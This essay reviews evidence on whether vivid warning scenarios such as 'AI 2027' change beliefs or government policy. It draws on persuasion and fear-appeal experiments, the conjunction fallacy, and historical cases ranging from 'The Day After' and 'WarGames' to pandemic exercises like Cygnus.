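Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment that randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027* or something else. The nearest test came shortly before its release. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, mostly academics. Each read one of four passages. One came from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near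 future. The others were an account of alignment worries by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies, and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk.

The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including one on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. They became slightly more worried on average, but Field found no statistically significant effect. The vivid scenario did no better than the magazine article. One participant complained that a passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

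This is weak evidence that scenarios fail to persuade experts. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the 0.36 SD in the science-funding experiment. About 90% of the people Field invited did not take part, and a short excerpt leaves little room to develop a scenario. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a few vivid pages will convert sceptical experts.

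*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* included a dummy argument among the real ones. It was presented as a reason to think advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music. The dummy was among the weakest at raising people's estimates of the danger, yet participants rated it the third most compelling, and its overall results were similar to those of the real arguments. People may partly be responding to being told that they are about to read about a threat. An experiment that compares reading a scenario with reading nothing would attribute any such effect to the story.

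*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a survey of 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tested the effect of telling people that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions. The warnings gave the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no date. Together, the three warnings raised concern about unemployment, but they did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. An earlier date did not generally produce more concern than a later one.

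UC Merced, Menon's university, reports in *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) that only the 2060 warning significantly increased worry about job loss when each warning was compared separately with the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible. The experiment was run in March 2024, and a date two or three years away might seem more believable now than it did then. But if their explanation is right, setting a catastrophe in the near future makes it more urgent but less believable, so a writer cannot assume that a nearer date will worry readers more.

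### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think stories of AI takeover do damage even when people believe them, because they distract from discrimination, misinformation and other harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. A control group read no headlines, while other participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI.

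Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The control group read nothing, so some of the increase may reflect the mere mention of a threat, as with the argument about music.

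Reading about existential risks from AI did not consistently make people less worried about its immediate harms. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that existential risks distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

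This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry about AI, but it doesn't settle whether institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, points out that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can add one worry to another without giving up the first, but a regulator with ten investigators has to take some off discrimination cases to put them on loss of control, and a survey of individuals can't detect that shift.

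### What stories usually achieve

Single experiments can mislead, so researchers also combine many of them in a meta-analysis. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled experiments on whether people move towards the view that a story supports. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.17 for beliefs (37 studies, 7,376 people) and 0.19 for attitudes (40 studies, 7,132 people). A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.35 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

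Braddock and Dillard found a correlation of 0.17 for intentions, across 28 studies with 5,211 people. The correlation for behaviour was the highest, at 0.23, but it came from only five studies with 978 people, too few to safely conclude that stories change what people do more than what they think. Stories seem to influence people at several steps, including some that matter for a warning. It remained unclear whether a story being fictional makes a difference.

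Other reviews are less encouraging for a long written scenario. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of only 0.063, or about 0.13 SD. Audio and video stories had significant effects, but printed ones did not. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, which also drew on health research, found that statistics were better at changing beliefs and attitudes, and stories at changing intentions. It attributes this to beliefs and attitudes depending more on reasoning, and intentions more on feeling.

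If that holds for AI, a story with supporting forecasts is better than a story alone. *AI 2027* includes both, although hurried readers may read only the story. Most of the health messages, though, were about things people could already picture, such as an illness. A story might help more when readers can't picture the danger.

### Fear and what to do with it

Much of the power that people attribute to scenarios comes from fear. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended action by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, compared with less frightening messages or none. They found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

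Three of the more detailed results matter for scenarios:

- The effect was 0.43 SD when the message told people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 SD when it did neither.
- Messages that recommended doing something once had an effect of 0.43 SD, against 0.21 SD for something people had to keep doing.
- Highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, although this comparison rests on only 21 samples.

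Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed an explanation for why the recommended action matters so much. In her account, people ignore a threat unless they think it is serious and could affect them. A threat that meets both conditions makes them afraid, and they then consider whether they can do anything that would work. If they think they can, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry with whoever raised it. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, found that strong fear combined with a strong message about what people can do changed behaviour most, and that fear can also lead to defensive avoidance.

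The two meta-analyses disagree less than they seem to. A message without a feasible action can move the average reader slightly in the intended direction while driving some readers away. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore reject the claim that such messages do more harm than good, but support the claim that they work less well than messages that include a feasible action.

*AI 2027* describes serious dangers but gives most readers little they can do about them. Its slowdown ending depends on a committee vote and on technical work inside one company, and ordinary readers can't take part in either. Douthat quickly set the scenario aside, which fits Witte's account of fear without a remedy, though he may have done so because he was busy. Some readers can do more. A legislator can propose an inspection law, and an engineer at an AI company can object to a launch. By this reasoning, a scenario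 that comes with a plan, such as the later *AI 2040*, should influence readers more.

The result for one-off actions is less encouraging, because protecting people from misaligned AI probably requires years of research, inspection and diplomacy. A frightening story may help to win a single vote, but it would have to lead to a decision, such as a law with a permanent budget, that keeps the work going after the fear has faded.

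It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. Most of the messages concerned health, and the recommended action usually protected the person who took it. In the 45 samples from the general population, the average effect was only 0.14 standard deviations, and its confidence interval reached zero.

### How detail misleads

A story can also persuade people through an error in reasoning. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes how people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. In one experiment, professional forecasters at a 1982 conference estimated probabilities for the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A separate group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would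 be suspended, and gave significantly higher probabilities.

To see why this is a mistake, imagine 1,000 ways in which 1983 could have gone. Suppose the two countries suspend relations in ten of them, and in four of those ten the Soviet Union has also invaded Poland. The longer story comes true four times and the shorter statement ten times. No choice of numbers can put the longer story ahead, because every history that contains both events is also a history that contains the suspension. In symbols, where S is the suspension and I the invasion,

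P(I and S) = P(S) × P(I given S) ≤ P(S)

The last factor is a probability, so it can't be more than 1.

The forecasters also could not have misread the shorter statement as "a suspension without an invasion", because nobody saw both statements, as Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people judging how well a description fits their picture of the world. An invasion gives the two governments a reason to break off relations, so the longer story seems to make more sense. Yudkowsky applies the lesson to futurists, whose predictions can become more convincing with each added detail while becoming less likely to come true.

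The forecasters can be partly defended. Some of those who considered only the suspension may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, which the other group was told about. On this view, their mistake was a failure of imagination that the longer statement helped to correct. But the two groups' estimates are still inconsistent, because anyone who gives the invasion and suspension together a 3% chance has to give the suspension at least 3%.

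A reader of *AI 2027* faces the same choice. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to AI killing almost everyone by the end of 2030, then reads the race ending and gives that whole sequence of events 10%. These estimates are inconsistent, because the race ending includes that event and so can't be more likely than it. The reader may have been swayed by the detail and should lower the second estimate, or may have learned of a route to disaster they had overlooked and should raise the first. To decide which to change, the reader has to check the steps of the story. It also helps to ask how many of 100 possible futures contain an event, because people make this error much less often when they think in frequencies.

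Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning expected a Carter victory more than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. The effect depends on how easily people can picture the event. People asked to imagine having a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms judged themselves less likely to catch it.

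The letters from 2050 produced a similarly mixed result. On a seven-point scale, parents who read the stranger's letters rated the good future 0.42 points less likely than parents who read the report did. For the child's letters, the difference was 0.30 points. Estimates for the bad future did not clearly differ. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. But *AI 2027* also presents a bad ending and a better one. If its readers respond the same way, the slowdown ending could leave them less hopeful that slowing down is possible.

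*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a test with a more hopeful result, though it involved only 42 people, recruited from an online group for LessWrong readers. About half first imagined being president of the United States and learning that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control China's military. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining the crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely. With about 21 people in each group, the result is only a reason to run a larger experiment.

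### Several futures instead of one

All these effects are most troubling when people read only one scenario. A single detailed story can become the starting point for every later estimate, so professional scenario planners usually write several, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend. In 2023 the British government's Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints and another in which it disrupts the workforce. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has also published five, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off.

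Presenting a set of scenarios makes it harder for readers to mistake one of them for the forecast, though they can still commit the conjunction error by overestimating how likely each one is. Readers can also look for measures that would help in most of the scenarios, such as the ability to find out quickly what an AI system has done.

But sets of scenarios are probably less effective as alarms. Someone who reads that AI may take over, disappoint, or merely disrupt the job market can easily avoid thinking about the frightening possibility. Powdthavee and colleagues say that even two contrasting futures may have weakened their letters, and suggest testing messages with one outcome. Even if a minister's staff have a full set, they may base their plan on the one story that caught the minister's attention.

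### From a survey answer to a government decision

These experiments differ greatly from reading a real scenario and making a real decision. Participants usually spent a few minutes on a headline, a passage or a short exercise, whereas *AI 2027* takes hours to read with its supplements. A longer story could have a larger effect on people who finish it, but many won't. Powdthavee and colleagues paid their participants, but still had to exclude almost a third of those otherwise eligible for not opening both descriptions of the future. Exclusions were more common in the letter groups than in the report group.

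Researchers also tend to measure the effect straight away. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked their questions right after the writing task, and in about four-fifths of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' fear meta-analysis, researchers measured the effect on the same day as the message. This may matter less than it seems, because the effects were on average at least as large in samples where researchers waited more than two weeks. But those were different studies, often about different behaviour, so they can't show how long the effect of any one message lasts.

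People's stated support is also a poor guide to what they will do when acting requires a sacrifice. The one clear test of behaviour in the newer experiments involved a 50-cent donation, which is much easier than voting against a party one otherwise likes or delaying a product while a competitor goes ahead.

The main limitation is that almost everyone in these studies was a member of the public or a student. Field's experts were an exception, but they were not government officials. Officials may be harder to influence because they know more about the subject, and better-informed people in the science-funding experiment hardly changed their attitudes. They may also be easier to influence because they have the power to act, which is what makes fear useful in Witte's account. The experiments cannot show which matters more. Researchers could test the effect on officials directly by sending a scenario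 to a random half of a legislature's offices and a plain report with the same arguments to the other half, then counting the hearings, questions and bills that followed.

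## Earlier fictional warnings and government exercises

Several leaders have seen or read a fictional warning not long before their governments acted on the danger it described, and people who defend AI scenarios often cite these cases. It is hard to tell whether the leaders would have done the same without the story, because researchers can't run a randomized experiment to find out.

### *The Day After* and Ronald Reagan

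On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, to about 100 million viewers. Families in and around Kansas City go about their lives, one of them planning a wedding, while a crisis in Germany gets worse. Then the missiles arrive, and most of the main characters die.

The boldest claim for the film comes from its director, Nicholas Meyer. In JoBlo's *Did 1983's The Day After prevent a nuclear war?*, he says that it sent President Reagan into "such a tailspin" that he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. Meyer said in 2010 that the popular story of Reagan sending him a telegram crediting the film was a myth.

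Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983 that he had watched the film at Camp David that morning and that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He went on to write, in a passage that retellings usually omit, that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Deterrence was already his policy. Two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" as an argument for continuing as before. His secretary of state, George Shultz, defended the administration's policy on ABC straight after the film.

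Some historians still think the film mattered. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Beth Fischer had made a similar case in her 1997 book *The Reagan Reversal*, which American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* summarises. Fischer pointed to three events that made Reagan more afraid of an accidental war:

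- In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.
- In October, Reagan saw the film.
- In November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83 alarmed Soviet leaders so much that they put forces on alert.

By January 1984 Reagan was using milder language about the Soviet Union.

The three causes fell within three months, so nobody can measure the effect of any one of them. In his notes, Reagan gave more weight to real events. In the entry where he planned to take over the film, he also described a "most sobering" briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. He wanted new channels to Moscow because, he wrote, the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked". His national security adviser later recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was on Reagan's mind that month, according to the National Security Archive (2013), which collected the declassified papers. In June 1984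 Reagan wrote of the Soviets, "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and wanted to meet their leader face to face.

Reagan had also begun to change course before he saw the film. In April 1982 he told Americans in a radio address that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In February 1983 he talked with the Soviet ambassador for two hours, against the wishes of his hard-line advisers.

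Reagan's decisions did not change soon after the film. Overpeck (2012) recounts in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* that he went ahead with deploying new missiles in Europe and sped up research on defences against Soviet ones. More than a year passed before the two governments resumed arms talks. The treaty came four years after the film, when the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. American officials have credited their own military build-up for the treaty, but Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and other Soviet leaders denied that the build-up had intimidated them. The film probably deepened a horror of nuclear war that Reagan already felt, but the evidence doesn't link it to any particular decision.

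### What the film did to its audience

Campaigners on both sides expected *The Day After* to transform public opinion. Supporters of a nuclear freeze, who wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties, while conservatives predicted hysteria. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran national telephone surveys on the evening of the film's broadcast, before and after it aired. They found no transformation in people's views of nuclear war or armaments and no new wave of activism, but support for Reagan unexpectedly rose.

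Support for a nuclear freeze had little room to grow. Overpeck cites 1982 polls in which as many as eight in ten Americans already backed one. In a University of Chicago thesis, Powell found that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had already peaked in 1982, the year before the film.

A second study gives a different impression because its questions were not mainly about policy. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on people's minds the second time, and more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched. But they also felt less able to help prevent a war, thought themselves less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive. Research on fear appeals would predict roughly these results for a message with no remedy,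 except for the increased intention to act.

Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity itself had an effect. Other news may have contributed. That same week, the first of the new American missiles reached West Germany, and the Soviet delegation walked out of arms talks in protest. The film got enormous attention but did not win new support for the policy its keenest promoters wanted.

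### *WarGames* and the security of computers

*WarGames* (1983) is more likely to have changed policy. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games connects to a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a world war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. A few days later he interrupted a White House meeting to describe the plot, then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether somebody could break into its most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

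Most accounts of this exchange, including the one above, rely on the journalist Fred Kaplan. As Kaplan (2016) explains, Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepted foreign communications, so Latham was well placed to know how vulnerable American systems were. He became the main author of National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed in September 1984, 15 months after seeing the film. It was the first presidential directive on computer security.

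The link from story to decision is unusually clear here. Reagan saw the film and within days asked a question about it, and the official who had to answer went on to write the policy. Experts had been worried for much longer. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military. According to EncycloReader's *WarGames*, he assured them that even a secure military computer might allow remote access so that people could work at weekends. Ware had been writing about such weaknesses since 1967, but in 16 years his reports had not led a president to ask about them.

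Real hackers soon added to the pressure. In the summer of 1983 the FBI traced break-ins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and at other institutions to a group of young men in Milwaukee. One of them, aged 17, testified to Congress that September, at hearings where members also watched a clip from *WarGames*. By the time Reagan signed the directive, real break-ins had shown that teenagers could get into important computers. The film prompted Reagan to ask when he did, but a directive might have come without it, perhaps a few years later.

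It is harder to show that the directive made the country much safer. The directive put the NSA in charge of protecting computers throughout government and private business. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who cared about civil liberties, objected to giving a spy agency that role, and Congress passed a law overriding the directive. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA team still broke into the Pentagon's networks using publicly available tools. Of the five steps, *WarGames* clearly reached the fourth, a decision, but it is doubtful that it reached the fifth.

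### *The Cobra Event* and biological weapons

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a terrorist attacks New York with a genetically engineered virus. President Clinton read it and, by Liptak's account in *Pathogen induced collapse*, was so disturbed that he began asking officials about the country's defences. In May 1998 he signed two directives, one on terrorism and one on protecting critical infrastructure. That year his administration also sought hundreds of millions of dollars for defence against biological attack.

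MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) criticized the new policy as "an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction". It cited a *New York Times* report that the president's enthusiasm for the subject came largely from the novel. The evidence linking the novel to the two directives is weaker. OODA Loop's *TRC Bookstores Recommends* attributed the claim to "rumors inside the beltway" (Washington gossip).

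Clinton had other reasons to worry. In 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had also tried to spread anthrax. Clinton issued a counter-terrorism directive that June, two years before the novel came out, and in 1996 Congress funded training to help cities respond to chemical and biological attacks. If the novel had any effect, it sped up work that was already under way.

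As with *WarGames*, the same expert was involved in both the story and the policy. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had warned about biological weapons for decades, reportedly advised Preston on the plot. He was one of the scientists who briefed Clinton at the White House in April 1998. Preston had planned to write about anthrax and is said to have switched to the less plausible engineered virus on Lederberg's advice.

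In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The government treated people who might have been exposed with antibiotics from a national stockpile of medicines created in 1999. If the novel helped to create the stockpile, this is the best historical example of what AI scenario writers hope for. The stockpile was useful even though the novel described a different germ.

### *The Battle of Dorking*

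A much older story, *The Battle of Dorking*, caused a sensation but changed little. George Chesney, a serving army officer, published it anonymously in *Blackwood's Magazine* in May 1871. In the story, an unnamed German-speaking power destroys the Royal Navy with secret weapons, lands an army and defeats Britain's badly organised volunteers at Dorking, south of London. Deakin University's *The Battle of Dorking* describes the story as Chesney's warning that Germany's recent victory over France had left Britain in a precarious position. A booklet edition sold more than 80,000 copies in June alone.

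In a speech at Whitby that September, the prime minister, William Gladstone, warned his audience against "alarmism". He complained that such stories made Britain look ridiculous abroad and in practice made the public spend more and more money.

Britain's army reform of 1871 was already under way when Chesney's story appeared. The war secretary, Edward Cardwell, had put his army bill before Parliament three months earlier, in February, and Prussia's victories over France had already given Britain a reason to reform. The invasion Chesney described never came. Better defences may have deterred one, but Germany had no navy in 1871 that could have challenged the British fleet, so Gladstone was probably right that the danger was remote.

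Chesney's story influenced fiction more than defence. Later writers imagined dozens of other invasions, and some put the year in the title. The *Daily Mail* serialised one of these, William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910*, in 1906.

### Two exercises that found the right problems

Governments also write detailed disaster stories for their own use. In an exercise, officials act out their response to an invented emergency, usually with experts on hand to make it realistic. Exercises should have advantages over novels because the participants have the power to act, give the story their full attention, and finish with a list of things to fix.

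More than 900 people, including ministers, took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic in Britain over three days in October 2016. The pandemic was expected to kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The final report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It also raised doubts about whether social care could support large numbers of patients whom hospitals needed to discharge.

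By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had fully dealt with only eight of the report's 22 detailed lessons. That spring, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without testing them for the virus. *Module 1* (2024), the first report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, has a section titled "A lack of action" on past exercises.

The inaction had several causes. From 2018, officials moved from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The findings also reached too few people. In *Lloyd*, an article for the local government magazine *The MJ*, Peters reported evidence that Whitehall had kept the lessons secret from local councils, even though councils arrange much of England's social care. Because Cygnus was about influenza, its planners thought more about coping with a disease that had already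 spread widely than about stopping one. Alice, a smaller exercise in 2016, had involved a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it had even less influence.

Cygnus was partly successful. It led officials to draft emergency legislation for a flu pandemic, which they adapted into the Coronavirus Act, and Parliament passed the act within a week in March 2020. But the government had not prepared enough protective equipment, staff or care home places.

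The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, came even closer to what happened. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services led federal agencies and 12 states through a simulated pandemic that began in China and reached the United States with returning travellers. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. A draft report in October 2019 found that the department lacked the money and clear authority to lead the response, that states did not know whom to ask for supplies, and that American factories could not make enough masks and other protective equipment.

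All these problems appeared in 2020. States bid against each other for equipment, and nurses reused masks. In late February President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response in place of the health secretary, and in mid-March the federal disaster agency took over coordinating it. But Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence than Cygnus that governments ignore warnings. The new virus was spreading in China by December 2019, about two months after the draft report, which was too little time to build factories. Officials could have acted sooner, though, because they already knew the national stockpile was short of masks. It had given out about 85 million of the most protective kind during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government had never fully replaced them.

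### What the more successful stories share

The table sets the six cases side by side.

| Warning | Powerful audience | Measure already available | What followed | What else pushed the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | Reagan | Deterrence, missile defence | Little immediate change; softer language within months | Airliner shooting, Able Archer, earlier talks |
| *WarGames* | Reagan | Security rules that the NSA could run | Directive after 15 months; Congress partly undid it | Real hackers |
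| *The Cobra Event* | Clinton | Stockpile and other biodefence plans | Directives and funding in 1998 | Tokyo attack, laws and orders of 1995–96 |
| *The Battle of Dorking* | Gladstone, who was hostile | Army reform | Reform that had already begun | Germany's defeat of France |
| Cygnus | Ministers and officials | 22 lessons | Draft law; most lessons unfinished | Flu at the top of the risk register |
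| Crimson Contagion | Federal and state officials | Recommendations in a draft report | Little before COVID-19 arrived | Mask shortage known since 2009 |

*WarGames* and *The Cobra Event* each reached a president who could act on it. In both cases, experts had proposals ready, which officials also need when a policy window opens. Both presidents had reason to believe in the danger, because specialists already believed in it and real events either had supported their view or soon did.

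A powerful audience, a ready measure and a believable threat may help a warning lead to action, but they are not enough. Cygnus had all three. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, took part, the government had a list of improvements to make, and it ranked pandemic flu as its most serious civil risk.

One difference is what each warning required. Latham had a week to answer one question from the president, and the eventual result was a directive for the president to sign. The lessons of Cygnus needed years of work and money from many organisations, with no public deadline and no one outside government who could check on progress. The draft pandemic law, the part of Cygnus that did get results, was much more like the directive. Signing a document is easier than maintaining a stock of masks for ten years. Most AI safety proposals, such as inspecting laboratories or verifying an international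 agreement, are more like maintaining the stock because they require continuing work.

The UK inquiry tried to fix this problem for future exercises. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the inquiry wants each government in the UK to publish its findings within three months of an exercise and a plan of action within six. The UK Government (2025) has since published updates on its progress with regular exercises and with publishing their lessons, changes brought about by a real pandemic rather than by the exercise that anticipated one.

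The measures available to a government also affect which way it responds. Latham had worked for the NSA, and his directive gave the NSA more power. Reagan wanted deterrence and missile defence before he saw *The Day After*, and he wanted them more afterwards. A frightening story seems to strengthen whatever proposal a leader's advisers already favour. This helps a scenario writer only if those advisers favour something that would reduce the danger.

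Each of the four stories had to persuade a government of a danger that already had some precedent. Everyone who watched *The Day After* knew about Hiroshima. Spies had broken into communications long before *WarGames*, Aum Shinrikyo had attacked Tokyo before Preston wrote his novel, and Chesney's readers had just seen France collapse. These cases suggest that a story can make people take existing evidence seriously, but they provide little evidence about whether a story could replace a first real incident. The stories also were not final warnings. After *WarGames*, governments had decades of further break-ins to learn from, and a slow or mistaken response was not fatal.

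The cases also can't show what happens when a predicted date turns out to be wrong, because none of them depends on one. *WarGames* and *The Day After* take place in roughly the present. Chesney's narrator is an old man telling his grandchildren about an invasion 50 years earlier. Nobody could discredit these stories by waiting for a certain year to pass, as people can with *AI 2027*.

An undated warning gives readers no reason to act this year. In September 1914, after the First World War had begun, a publisher reissued Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* with a new preface. The preface opened with the thought that a warning cannot have achieved much if it fits the next generation just as well, then applied Chesney's warning to 1914.

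### The stories nobody remembers

The biggest problem with these examples is selection bias. People remember *WarGames* partly because President Reagan acted after seeing it. They have mostly forgotten the stories that changed nothing, so a list of famous cases makes successful warnings look much more common than they are.

Suppose that writers produce 100 frightening stories about real dangers, and three of them change government policy. All three become famous for it. Of the other 97, people remember only two. Anyone who looks back will then find five well-known stories, three of which worked, and may conclude that a frightening story has a 60% chance of changing policy. The true figure is 3%. In general, if s is the share of stories that succeed, f is the share of failures that people remember, and people remember every success, the apparent success rate is

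s / (s + f × (1 − s))

The fewer failures people remember, the closer this gets to 100%, however rare success really is.

Although the numbers are invented, many real stories have been forgotten. The Riddle of the Sands' *1871, Reactions to The Battle of Dorking* lists many of the replies, sequels and parodies published within months of Chesney's story, including *The Cruise of the Anti-Torpedo* and *The Hens Who Tried to Crow*. Hardly anyone reads them now. *The Day After* also had competitors. NBC showed *World War III*, a miniseries about a Soviet invasion of Alaska, in 1982, and *Testament*, a film about a Californian town dying of radiation sickness, reached cinemas in late 1983. No one credits either with leading to a treaty. Reagan watched several hundred films at Camp David during his presidency. Most were not warnings, and people regularly cite only two or three as influences on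 policy.

Researchers have occasionally measured a fictional warning's failure to change public opinion. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a long series in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. UN officials were worried enough to protest. William Adams, who had also worked on the surveys about *The Day After*, polled people before and after the series. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reported that 49% thought beforehand that the UN was doing a good job, and 50% of those he polled again thought so afterwards.

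The record may also be missing some successes. A minister who got an idea from a thriller might prefer to credit an intelligence report, and Reagan was unusual in telling a room full of officials about a film. But hidden successes are probably much rarer than forgotten failures, because so many stories appear and governments make so few major policy changes.

For government exercises, the bias is the opposite. After a disaster, journalists and investigators search the archives for anyone who predicted it, so the exercises that become famous are those that officials failed to act on. Exercises that led to good preparation, or that planned for disasters that never came, attract little notice. Comparing *WarGames* with Cygnus is therefore weak evidence that fiction prompts governments to act and exercises don't.

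Dark Winter, an American exercise of June 2001 about a smallpox attack, is a counterexample. Its organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney that September, and within months the government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. But the briefing was nine days after the September 11 attacks, and the anthrax letters arrived soon afterwards, so once again real events also gave the government reason to act.

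## Who read AI 2027 and what they did

*AI 2027* had a large audience within weeks, and its readers included the vice president of the United States. Government decisions made because of it are much harder to find.

### Attention

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that within a few weeks of the launch on 3 April 2025, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website, and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They also gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Their interviewers ranged from the *New York Times* technology podcast Hard Fork to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that benefit the world, also interviewed Kokotajlo.

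The figures come from the team itself, and many visitors will not have finished the scenario. A million visitors is still a lot for a forecast with technical appendices. But it is only about 1% of the audience for *The Day After*, which barely changed public opinion, so *AI 2027* is unlikely to have changed it much either. Any influence on governments probably came through a few well-placed readers.

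The team did not pursue those readers especially hard. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo said the project's top priority was getting the ideas right, followed by explaining them engagingly to a wide audience, with reaching specific powerful groups "maybe third". Another reader objected that this did not match the urgency of the message, and suggested founding an advocacy group and asking followers to call Congress. Kokotajlo answered that his skill was forecasting and that others were already doing advocacy.

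### Belief

In the AXRP episode published in August 2026, Lifland said the scenario got more attention than he had expected, at about the 90th percentile of his forecast. Most of it was positive, he said, and some came from people who thought the scenario was wrong but worth reading. He believed many readers had become more open to the idea that AGI could arrive quickly, which he considered a change in the right direction. But he said that because of the title, more people focused on 2027 itself than the team had anticipated, and some were annoyed to learn that the year was not the team's median estimate.

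He was disappointed by how few good scenarios people wrote in reply. In an early one, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the most dangerous advances into the next decade. Professional scenario writers also made some use of *AI 2027*. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) names it among the projects it contacted for informal feedback while preparing its own scenarios.

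Lifland also thought that people who came into AI safety through *AI 2027* probably understood the danger more clearly than if they had come to it another way. If he is right, the scenario changed what some people work on as well as what they believe. However, this was his impression, not a survey result, and people who disliked the scenario are less likely to have joined the field. A training programme could test this by asking applicants what first interested them in AI safety, then checking whether those who name *AI 2027* can explain more precisely than other applicants how people might lose control of AI.

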